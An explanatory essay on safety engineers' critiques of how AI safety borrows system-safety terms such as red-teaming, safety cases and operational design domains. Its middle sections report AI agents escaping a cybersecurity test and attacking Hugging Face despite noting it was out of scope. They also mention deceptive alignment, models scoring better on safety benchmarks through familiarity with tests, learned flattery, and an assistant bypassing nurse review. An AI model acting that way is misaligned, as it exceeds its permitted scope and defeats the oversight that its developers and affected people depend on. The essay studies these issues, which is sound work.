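# Safety engineers' critiques of how AI safety uses risk analysis

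## What safety engineers object to in AI safety

System safety is the engineering discipline that finds, evaluates and controls hazards in a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Engineers practise it on aircraft, railways, weapons and nuclear plants. AI safety is a younger field whose members, mostly machine-learning researchers, try to prevent AI systems from causing harms such as car crashes or the loss of human control over very capable machines. In the last few years they have adopted much of system safety's vocabulary, including "hazard analysis", "defence in depth" and "safety case". A number of safety engineers object that AI safety adopted these terms but left out much of the work behind them.

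One objection concerns the term "red-teaming", which AI companies use for probing a chatbot for harmful outputs and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, pointed out that security engineers use it for a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices an intruder and responds, which chatbot probing does not test. She thought the AI researchers probably wanted boundary or stress testing, an established way of finding unknown failures with extreme inputs. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, draws the same distinction and adds that the AI version may involve no hacking. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), made the new meaning official by defining AI red-teaming as a structured search for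 flaws, often "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI".

The two professions use the same word for different activities. Khlaaf insists that the difference matters, and whether she is right depends on what people commit to doing when they use the word.

### The basic terms

A motorised garage door can illustrate safety engineers' objections. The door closes by itself in the evening, and a light beam across the opening should make it reverse if anything is in the way.

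A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent, such as a crushed child or a dented car. A *fault* is a defect in the system, such as a line of control software that ignores the beam during the first second of travel. A *failure* happens when the system stops performing a required function or performs it outside its limits, so this door fails when it meets an obstacle and keeps going. The fault can exist for years without causing a failure, as long as nothing blocks the beam in that first second. Khlaaf warns that standards define these terms differently, and she takes her definitions from an international vocabulary of systems and software engineering.

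A system can cause harm even when nothing fails. Suppose the door's sensor beam sits forty centimetres above the floor, as designed, and a toddler crawls underneath it. The door can close on the toddler even though every part works as specified. Engineers therefore distinguish safety from reliability. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give the dominant industry definition of *safety*: a safe system is free from, or does not cause, unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. How much risk people accept depends on the setting. The high beam might be acceptable in a warehouse that only adults enter, but it would not be in a nursery. Anyone claiming that the door is safe therefore needs to specify where it is installed and who walks under it.

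*Assurance* is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system has a required property. For the door, it would include measurements of the closing force, an analysis of who or what might be in the opening, and an argument for why these show that the door is safe. The door could still be safe without any of this, but nobody would have good reason to believe it.

*Hazard* is harder to define because engineers disagree about what it means. Some use it for a state of the system that can lead to a loss (the door coming down with someone beneath it), and others for a potential source of harm (the heavy door).

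### What AI safety borrowed, and why

An earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues (2016), had framed the field around accidents, meaning cases where a designer had some objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, replaced that with four lines of research, the pillars of the agenda:

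- **Robustness** is the ability of a model to withstand attackers and rare events. Their example is the stop sign, which a self-driving car may meet tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.
- **Monitoring** covers the detection of malicious use, of unusual inputs and of functions that lie hidden in a model.
- **Alignment** means building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to write down.
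- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning against wider dangers in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that monitoring and systemic effects make this idea of safety broader than the one in the 2016 agenda. The last pillar, systemic safety, can also be confused with system safety, which is a way of managing hazards in any kind of system. The 2021 agenda defines systemic safety as a set of uses for machine learning.

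In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues look to engineering partly because of timing. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also cite the internet, whose designers did not have safety or security in mind, and say that decades of patches have not made up for this. They expect competition to push companies into shortcuts, and give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where two crashes within five months killed 346 people. For lessons on operating powerful models, they look to nuclear power plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are dangerous to operate but have relatively few catastrophes.

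The AI safety researchers who borrowed from safety engineering knew from the start that they could not simply copy its procedures. In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues agree with the critics that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and that we should expect methods for software not to carry over to machine learning. An optimisation process, rather than a programmer, sets a model's millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read those weights as instructions. Engineers can test such a model only case by case. It has no separate modules to which they could trace an error, and it can acquire abilities that nobody planned.

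A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed much more. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) Their complaint was about their own side: the literature on existential risk from AI relied on "inchoate hazard analysis". They wanted precision, and they went for it to concepts which, they wrote, had stood the test of time in dozens of industries. At the centre is an equation:

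Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here stands for the severity and prevalence of a hazard, and they say the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by being far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Of the pillars, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazards inherent in the model, and systemic safety works on all three factors. They extend the formula by dividing by the ability to cope with an accident. For an existential catastrophe that ability is zero, so the risk is infinite. Read literally, the formula can't be used to compare two such risks, because both are infinite even if one is less likely.

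Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture, alarm fatigue, production pressure and the resources of safety teams among the causes of accidents. They reject the search for a single root cause and adapt a diagram of organisational control from the system-safety literature. The common complaint that AI safety researchers consider only the model and ignore the organisation around it therefore does not apply to this paper.

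A safety engineer would begin with a particular system in a particular place, such as the light beam on one nursery door rather than light beams in general. The paper instead applies its risk analysis to anomaly detection, which is a research topic, and ends with a sheet on which researchers assess the contribution of their own papers. They can fill in the paper's equation, loosely, without having a particular system in mind.

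The next large borrowing, in 2024, was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They also quote two founding papers that argued, from its record in other industries, for applying it to frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or beyond the capability of today's most advanced ones. Clymer and colleagues presented the safety case as a method that six UK industries use. Buhl and colleagues named nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, but admitted that it was still unclear what a frontier safety case would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, also in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them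 into their safety frameworks.

### Who the critics are

Critics take many of their ideas from two textbooks by Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety: *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* (2023). *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes her definition of system safety as the management of hazards. Under this definition, engineers find hazards, judge how serious they are, and remove or control them through analysis, design and management procedures. Management procedures cover a wide range of concerns, including the attitudes of managers, the psychology of operators, the licensing of critical staff and the effect of the law on accident investigations.

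*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe 2024, first presented at a workshop in 2020) compares the 2016 agenda with real accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Reporters concentrated on the software, which had not recognised a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but the human operator was also looking at a phone. The case superficially resembles the "absent supervision" that Leike and colleagues described in a separate AI-safety paper in 2017, but Uber already had a safeguard for operators who were in no position to step in. Managers could review how the operators behaved, but according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the US, they "rarely did so". The board named the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause. In the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the driver could have overridden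 the car at any moment, a property AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but had come to rely on the automation and did not act.

Raji and Dobbe call their work an initial investigation, and they picked their cases to fit the agenda's categories, so it can't be used to estimate how often organisations rather than algorithms are the main cause. It does show that an AI system can have the safety feature researchers recommend and still kill someone, because the people around it do not use the feature.

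Dobbe, now at Delft University of Technology, applied Leveson's lessons to AI at more length in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His 2025 brief responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, and argues that the field confuses safety with model reliability. He credits the report with recommending system-safety approaches, but regrets that the recommendation is missing from its executive summary. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a similar view, describing model-focused audits and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". It recommends senior posts for safety staff and organisations that reward curmudgeons.

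Other critics, including Khlaaf, come from assurance, where the everyday work is judging whether evidence supports a claim. According to the AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf* page, she has led safety audits on systems from drones to large nuclear plants, as well as the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are specialists in dependable computing from City St George's in London and the research institute SRI International. In their two-page paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they ask engineers to give up on "safe AI" and work on the safe use of AI, by treating the model as an untrusted component and checking it from outside. Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, the first two in its Institute for Safe Autonomy and Morgan in the law school.

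These critics want different things. Feakins and colleagues want better frontier safety cases. They credit the existing ones with rigorous evaluation methods, and their case study covers two concerns from the AI-safety literature: models that help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing other goals. Khlaaf's 2023 paper is also constructive, and proposes a way to assess general-purpose models one application at a time.

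In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) regard existential risk as speculation and the AI arms race as a pretext, and they consider claims about what a model might autonomously attempt too vague to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby call the focus on existential risk a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, and they call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. Dobbe considers "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If he is right, it is hard to see what a well-made safety case for a general-purpose model could be about, and the York group is improving safety cases that should not exist.

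The critics also disagree about whether a model's capabilities can be hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that a finding that a model *could* help someone do harm is not a hazard in the engineering sense, because it comes without a context of use. They allow that systematic safety thinking can improve such evaluations. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a hazard can arise from a system's capabilities as well as its failures, and give the example of a model that tells a malicious user how to make a biological weapon. Their view on this question is closer to the AI labs' than to their fellow critics'. Bloomfield and Rushby also believed, in October 2025, that human-level AI was remote, but their advice to check models from outside does not depend on that forecast.

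The dispute extends to how people describe accidents. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skill and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The headlines were about machines going rogue. In an interview that accompanies the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf called this the wrong story and said OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. That may be true, but students of system safety learn to distrust single causes. A complete account of the incident would include both the agents' behavior and the missing containment.

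### Safety revisionism, and the reply

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and AI-safety organisations have replaced established methods and terms with ill-defined substitutes, and in doing so have lowered the bar for deployment, above all for military systems. They call this "safety revisionism". It harms the duty holder, the defence term for a person responsible for managing a risk. A duty holder who receives a "safety case" for software that helps select targets can reasonably assume that somebody decided how much risk is tolerable, worked through the hazards of using this software in this theatre, and argued that the remaining risk is below that limit. If "safety case" meant only that the model alone had passed a set of tests, she approves the system relying on work that nobody did, and it has what Khlaaf and Myers West call "only a veneer of safety".

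The title of their paper implies a motive, but their argument does not depend on one. They allow that the weakening may be inadvertent, and the duty holder is no better off if it is. Their evidence is mainly a comparison of definitions. They add the case of Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. They write that it evaluated capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and that it gave way to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The case shows that an institution adopted the newer approach, but not that it did so because of a misunderstood word.

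One reply is that fields often borrow words and adapt them to new purposes. "Red-teaming" is an example. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces it to military as well as cybersecurity practice, and a blog post, *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, says that security engineers took the term from the military and adapted it.

Fearnley and Habli explain the changing meaning of "safety" in AI as "concept creep", a term from psychology for the way that words about harm widen over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague at work. "Safety" in AI now covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as diminished emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, which can cause kinds of harm that a reactor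 control system could not. They see a benefit, because developers now have to specify which harms they mean, but also a danger that "safety" will become too broad to guide anyone. They take no position on whether the change is progress.

Habli is an author of both this even-handed paper and the York critique of frontier safety cases. The two positions are consistent, because widening "safety" to cover depression gives an analyst more harms to consider without removing any step of the analysis. A safety case originally covers a system from design to retirement, so using the term for an argument about the moment of release does remove steps.

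Feakins and colleagues argue that the rationale for borrowing a term from older industries collapses if none of their techniques come with it. This test is close to the right one but too lenient, because they concede that every paper they surveyed draws on the older literature somewhere, so on a literal reading every paper passes. The dispute should be decided term by term, by breaking each term's old meaning into the steps it committed people to and asking who now performs each step, under whatever name. If an AI company calls its chatbot probing "red-teaming" and separately checks whether its own staff would notice an attack and respond, the odd name does no harm. If the company doesn't make that check, a reader from the security world will still assume that it does.

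The test is also difficult for the critics to meet, because a changed definition alone does not prove that a step is missing, and a missing step is not always negligence. Khlaaf herself says that techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to machine-learning models, and that equivalents for these models are unfinished or do not exist. She adds that it is difficult even to decide how much risk from such a model is tolerable. On the first point, she agrees almost exactly with what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021. Some steps are absent because developers skipped them, and others because nobody yet knows how to perform them on a model whose designers control the learning process but not what the model learns. A duty holder cannot tell from the borrowed word alone which reason applies.

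## Separating safety from doing what was intended

Developers often defend an AI system as *aligned*, meaning roughly that it does what people intended or acts on their values. Khlaaf objects that this doesn't tell anyone whether the system is safe. Her argument has four steps:

1. Value alignment asks that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values throughout its operation. She takes this definition from a 2021 paper on verifying alignment.
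2. A *system requirement* is a statement of what a system should do to satisfy someone's intent or needs. Intent and needs are matters of human value, so value alignment is one kind of system requirement.
3. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment. That includes harm the system does while meeting its requirements, as well as harm from failed attempts to meet them.
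4. A system can therefore meet its requirements, alignment included, and still be unsafe. Alignment is not the same thing as safety, and it is not a subset of safety either.

In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the acceleration of a falling object. A car that cuts in front of a motorcyclist to reach the turning lane meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement. Analysts can't derive the safety requirement from the system requirement without considering who else might be on the road. In her procedure, they list the hazards, decide how to reduce each one, turn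 those decisions into safety requirements, and then assess the risk again.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because the safety rule about lane boundaries is also a requirement and serves a need that other road users have. Classing alignment as a requirement therefore does not put it outside safety. The driving example does support the narrower claim that a team can write down everything they want from a system, get all of it, and still hurt someone they had not thought about. Even the safety rule protects only road users who keep to the speed limit, so the car could obey both rules and still cause a crash with a speeding motorcyclist. The important difference between the two rules is that the second came from a search for possible harms, which engineers have to continue after they have written the rule.

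Khlaaf and Myers West are less clear about step 3. In one section they write that safety concerns failures in the attempt to meet a system's intent "and not the intent itself", and in the next they include harm that comes from the intent. The difference matters a great deal for the military systems they discuss. Software that helps select targets may lead to a strike on a school because it misread an image, or because it correctly carried out a policy that allowed the strike. An analyst who left out the intent would look only for the first kind of case. Khlaaf's 2023 definition covers both and is the better one to use.

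### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Dobbe takes a parallel argument about reliability from Leveson. Making components more reliable used to be a good way to make systems safer, because most accidents involved a component that broke. Leveson holds that this is no longer true, and that reliability and safety can even conflict. For example, a garage door that stops whenever its sensor is dirty is safer than one that ignores the sensor, but it closes less reliably.

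Dobbe claims that high reliability is not sufficient for safety. His example is facial recognition, which has become steadily more accurate. When used by people who want to persecute a group, an accurate system does more harm than a poor one. He also claims that high reliability is not necessary for safety. Aviation uses AI models to predict the weather, and although they are sometimes wrong, this is usually acceptable because crews can update the forecast with real-time measurements and pilots are trained to respond to sudden changes.

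Both claims are right, though the examples need some care. A defender of reliability could object that persecution is a crime committed with the system rather than an accident caused by it, and that no engineering discipline can make a tool safe regardless of who uses it. The garage door whose beam sits too high to detect a crawling toddler avoids this objection, because nobody is misusing the door. The weather example shows that a system can be safe with one unreliable component if something else catches that component's errors. Safety still depends on reliability elsewhere, since the measurements and the pilots' training have to be dependable, and an airline that dropped them would need much better forecasts.

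Dobbe argues that the International AI Safety Report confuses safety with reliability, citing its conclusion that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. The charge is a little unfair, because the report's glossary defines safety in terms of harm, as avoiding harmful outputs, and its examples include nefarious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Dobbe concedes that this definition leaves room for a wider view. His better complaint is that it locates the harm in a model's outputs. A wrong forecast that is a nuisance to a crew with live measurements is dangerous to a crew without them, and examining the forecast would not reveal the difference.

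### What alignment researchers mean by alignment

Whether Khlaaf's argument works against alignment researchers depends on what they mean by the word, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some define alignment narrowly. In a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano called a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such a system can still make mistakes, because it may not know enough to succeed. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) notes that OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also use definitions that do not depend on harm, which count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment even if nobody gets hurt.

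On the narrow definition, Khlaaf's conclusion is correct, because an assistant that tries to do what its user wants will try to help a user who is a burglar. This is an objection to anyone who infers, without further argument, that an aligned AI is safe, but not to Christiano, who was defining one problem among several and did not claim that solving it would make AI safe. Some people do make that inference. *Safety without alignment* (2023), which favours mathematical guarantees of safety, complains that people in the technology industry confuse alignment with safety. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He takes it to imply that development could safely resume afterwards. That would not follow if "alignment" had its narrow meaning there, because people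 with terrible plans could still use a perfectly obedient machine.

Other researchers include avoiding harm among their aims. Askell and colleagues (2021) chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their criteria because these "seem to capture the majority of what we want from an aligned AI". That quotation opens *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a critique that Dobbe co-wrote. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise wrote of models that *safely* pursue human values. Khlaaf's first two steps do not describe these researchers well, because someone who wants a harmless system already wants more than a system that carries out its user's intent.

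Khlaaf anticipated this reply. She writes that even if developers specify the values so as to prevent harm, they still need risk assessments and additional oversight. This second argument is about the work safety requires rather than how it is defined, and it is stronger than the first. Even when the goal is harmlessness, someone has to find out what that requires in a particular setting. Under the usual training method, crowd-workers rank a model's answers by criteria such as harmlessness. A worker who compares two answers about a drug dose may be able to tell which is more accurate, but she cannot know that a nurse will read the answer on a small screen that cuts off the last line.

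Researchers who favour a more ambitious kind of alignment report a related problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a model can satisfy every safety constraint and still cause subtle, hard-to-measure harm over long use. It also points out that people often prefer things that aren't good for them, such as flattery over the truth. A model trained on their preferences may learn to flatter them, and the harm then comes from the model doing what its training rewarded.

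Commercial incentives make it harder to tell safety work from work on making models do what was intended. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which takes up Khlaaf's charge that the two are conflated, quotes the complaint that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise". Training a model to follow instructions better makes it easier to sell and may also prevent some harms, but the developer needs separate evidence for the claim that it prevents harm.

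### When the system does not do what people intended

Machine-learning researchers have a stronger reply than pointing to the word "harmless", which is that training a system to follow human intent can be a safety measure. The examples so far have mostly concerned systems that do what someone wants. If a capable system pursues goals of its own, its failure to follow human intent itself causes harm, so training that prevents the failure also prevents that harm.

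One example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated and called a "misalignment incident". According to Großmann, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on anyway. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing it, and they should continue.

Khlaaf and Myers West had objected in 2025 that alignment measures rest on a "speculative ascription of autonomy" to models. After this incident, the claim that agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions and affect outsiders is hard to call speculative. Without deciding whether an agent really has goals, an analyst can record "the agent attacks a computer outside the test" as a hazardous event and look for ways to prevent it, just as she would for an autopilot that starts to descend without a command.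 Khlaaf's definition of safety already allows for this, because it includes failures in the attempt to meet an intent. Some alignment work therefore belongs among the controls in a safety analysis. Khlaaf is right that alignment as a whole is not a subset of safety, since much of it only makes a model more useful, but the two overlap. Großmann, despite his paper's title, calls alignment "an important form of risk control".

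Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that existing definitions of safety for computer-based systems need revisiting. Industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, and they assume that a human supervises the vehicle. A human driver can usually work out how to respond to something no analyst listed, such as a mattress sliding off the van in front. Without a driver, the machine needs some way of behaving acceptably in those situations, and alignment researchers work on a very similar problem.

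If alignment is a control, engineers need to know how reliable it is, and the evidence for its reliability is poor. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that no general procedure can decide whether a system with unrestricted computing power has a given non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify such a property when the range of inputs is open-ended. These are worst-case results, and a restricted system may be much easier to check. Großmann also cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) that raises a more practical concern. After they fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures, the models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, so a good score may partly reflect a model's familiarity with tests.

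Because of doubts like these, engineers want barriers that hold even if alignment fails, such as the external checks that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. These doubts are also a reason to present the case for alignment in a form that outsiders can challenge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this by diagramming its claims and the evidence for them.

Safety engineers can accept that alignment is a control, and perhaps an indispensable one for autonomous agents, while still maintaining that safety is separate from doing what was intended. Even perfect evidence that a system is aligned with its operator's intent would not protect the motorcyclist, the flattered user or the victims of an accurate facial recognition system.

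### What to write down

At this step, a practitioner writes down the system's intended function, the harms possible when it works as intended, and the harms possible when it fails. The table lists these for Khlaaf's car and for an invented language-model assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages for a nurse to check and send.

| Intended function | Possible harms when it works | Possible harms when it fails |
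|---|---|---|
| The car gets into the correct lane for a turn | A motorcyclist brakes hard to avoid the car and falls | The car misreads the markings and enters an oncoming lane |
| The assistant drafts accurate replies for a nurse to check | A patient who would have mentioned slurred speech on the phone gets a quick answer about headache tablets and never mentions it | A draft contains the wrong dose and the nurse misses it; the assistant sends a reply without waiting for the nurse |

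The assistant sending its own reply is an alignment failure in the narrow sense, and it is in the same column as an ordinary factual error. An analyst can consider both without settling any dispute about the model's goals.

The practitioner should first write down the intended function, before anything goes wrong. Großmann explains that if people reconstruct the intention after an accident, they can describe almost any harm as "unintended" and explain every failure as misalignment. The entry should also state whose intention it is, which Dobbe criticises the phrase "unintended harm" for hiding. A patient or nurse may be unable to foresee that a model will invent doses, but a developer who has seen it happen can. Known malfunctions therefore belong in the last column from the start, and the people who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing them.

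"Answers questions helpfully" is too vague for the first column. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, her comments to a US government agency, Khlaaf argues that without a clear idea of how people will use a system, nobody can determine its risks or how much they need to trust it. She accepts that tests of a model's capabilities may have to come before the risk assessment, because analysts do not yet fully understand how large language models fail. Such tests mostly help with the last column. To fill in the middle column, the practitioner has to talk to nurses and patients, then revisit it when the model improves, because nurses who rarely see a bad draft may stop checking drafts.

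## Describing the system and its operating conditions

In *type certification*, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against the airworthiness requirements for that kind of aircraft. Khlaaf notes that engineers have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She thinks it would be just as unproductive to insist on evaluating a general-purpose AI model for every conceivable task before assessing it for any one of them.

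After writing down a system's intended function, an analyst describes the conditions in which the system should perform it. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call this description the *operational design domain*, or ODD. It covers things like the type of road and the weather. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and clear-weather highway tests can't show whether it is.

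Every later safety claim depends on the operational design domain (ODD). In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the main claim about any system begins "While operating within its defined scope". *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, holds that all other guarantees lapse once a system leaves its ODD, even if it is physically able to continue. An ODD can include what people permit as well as what the machine can do. In the paper's example, a robot can find its way down a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours.

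### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf proposes five categories that apply to any AI system. They replace road types and weather, which don't help describe where a language model will be used. The table applies the categories to a hypothetical deployment in which a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to summarise patients' notes, so that a ward doctor can read half a page instead of forty pages.

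| Category | What it covers | Entry for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law, finance or human health | Human health: notes of adult patients on one general ward |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including the people whom the data describe and anyone who checks the output | The ward doctor reads and corrects the summaries; the patients are their subjects; hospital technicians run the software |
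| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard can arise, from training data and sensors to screens and maintenance | Typed notes, scanned letters, the summary screen, the supplier's updates to the model |
| Protected characteristics | Attributes such as race, disability or language that can expose people to discrimination | Age, language, disability, pregnancy |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose, such as data, money or staff | Patients' records, doctors' time |

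The second category requires developers to decide what role a person will play in the system. Khlaaf complains that developers point to a "human in the loop" without specifying this role, and she lists nine possibilities. A doctor whose role is to correct the summaries needs the original notes and enough time to read them. She needs neither if her role is only to be accountable when something goes wrong, but then her presence doesn't make patients safer.

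To generate scenarios, analysts choose one application and ask what could go wrong when entries from the other categories combine. For example, they might combine pregnancy, input data and the doctor. A patient's pregnancy is recorded only in a scanned letter from her midwife, but the software passes only typed text to the model. The model summarises that text accurately, and the doctor, seeing no mention of the pregnancy, prescribes a drug that can harm the fetus. If the analysts replace input data with maintenance, they might consider a scenario in which the supplier updates the model and the new version writes shorter summaries. These leave out drugs that a patient no longer takes, including the one that made her ill.

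Khlaaf gives three entries of her own. In one, a classifier misses skin cancer in patients who are not white because its training data under-represented them. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an error value instead of a number, the error carries over into the car's speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. In the third, a worker labeling training data suffers lasting distress from hateful material about her gender identity, even before anyone uses the product. In the full template, each entry also has a risk rating and a list of measures to reduce the risk.

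One weakness of the method is the number of combinations. Even with the application fixed, Khlaaf's subcategories allow more than 36,000 ways to pick one entry from each of the other four categories. She asks assessors to consider every subcategory, including those that do not look risky, but no hospital will discuss 36,000 scenarios, and she gives no rule for choosing among them. In practice, the categories are prompts for people who already know the ward, because someone has to know, for example, that midwives send scanned letters.

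The other weakness is that most of the categories don't set limits. An ODD for a car can exclude snow, but an analyst can use "pregnancy" and "patients' records" only to identify who or what might come to harm, not to decide when to switch the summariser off. She has to turn each scenario into a condition, such as "the software produces no summary if the record contains scanned pages". If she writes the condition precisely enough, a program can enforce it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write ODDs in a configuration language, using a car as the example.

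Other conditions are harder to enforce. The summariser may be safe only if the doctor has time to open the original notes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* includes a monitor that estimates from sensor data how likely it is that the system has left its ODD. This suits a robot or a car, but a hospital has no sensor that detects when a doctor is rushed. Deriving the ODD from past data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes for fields such as aviation, would not help much either. The hospital's records could show how often scanned letters turn up, but not how a tired doctor uses a summary.

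### How much of the system is AI

Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a range from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything", and the analyst's job gets harder as the AI does more.

Self-driving cars are near the first end because they contain plenty of traditional engineering. Engineers know how the traditional parts work and can use them as safeguards on the AI. Systems with one specific purpose, such as logistics, come next. Engineers can list the possible harms from these systems, estimate their size and work out how dependable the system has to be. Further along are systems like the summariser, in which a language model performs most of the functions and the rest is little more than a wrapper. At the far end, a general language model does almost anything that a person does at a computer, from programming to booking travel, and it is hard even to specify a correct result.

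As AI makes up more of a system, developers tend to drift from the *safe use of AI* towards *safe AI*. Safe use means designing the whole system to stay safe when the AI makes a mistake. Safe AI means trying to make the AI itself trustworthy, for instance through further training. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong direction. A language model has huge numbers of rare defects, and they expect training to leave many of them in place. They want external checks however large or small the AI's share of the system is.

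For the summariser, an ordinary program could compare each summary with the hospital's prescribing database and flag any missing drug or allergy. The hospital could also change a patient's name or sex in the notes, run them again and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this kind of probing for bias. Neither check would catch a summary that lists every drug but leaves out why a doctor stopped one of them. The hospital needs a person or another AI model to catch that omission.

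Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the checkers will often be AI too, but ask that they be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating this requires finding out how far to trust an opaque model, which is the problem of safe AI again on a smaller scale. The smaller scale does help, because comparing one summary with one set of notes is a much narrower task than answering whatever people type into a chatbot, and engineers can test a checker on the ward's own records. For tasks where nobody can specify a correct result, a checker has nothing definite to compare the output with.

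### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron for two reasons. First, safety belongs to a whole system of people, machines and surroundings, so a claim that a piece of software is safe is meaningless until someone specifies where it will run. The second reason is what he calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of the steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patches until, in the worst cases, nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case. He thinks it is more logical to build something simpler for many safety-critical jobs.

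The conceptual argument is sound, but it does not fully support the slogan. A hospital that builds a summariser on a general-purpose model has supplied the missing context and can assess the result. The practical argument should worry the hospital more, because the model can do thousands of things that the ward does not need, such as inventing a plausible diagnosis. The hospital should at least consider a program that only extracts drugs, allergies and diagnoses from the notes. Its summaries would be worse, but engineers could predict its behaviour.

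Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model writing the email never receives. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They would put the defences where the email arrives, in scanners and lists of malicious sites. They restrict their argument mainly to misuse and allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them.

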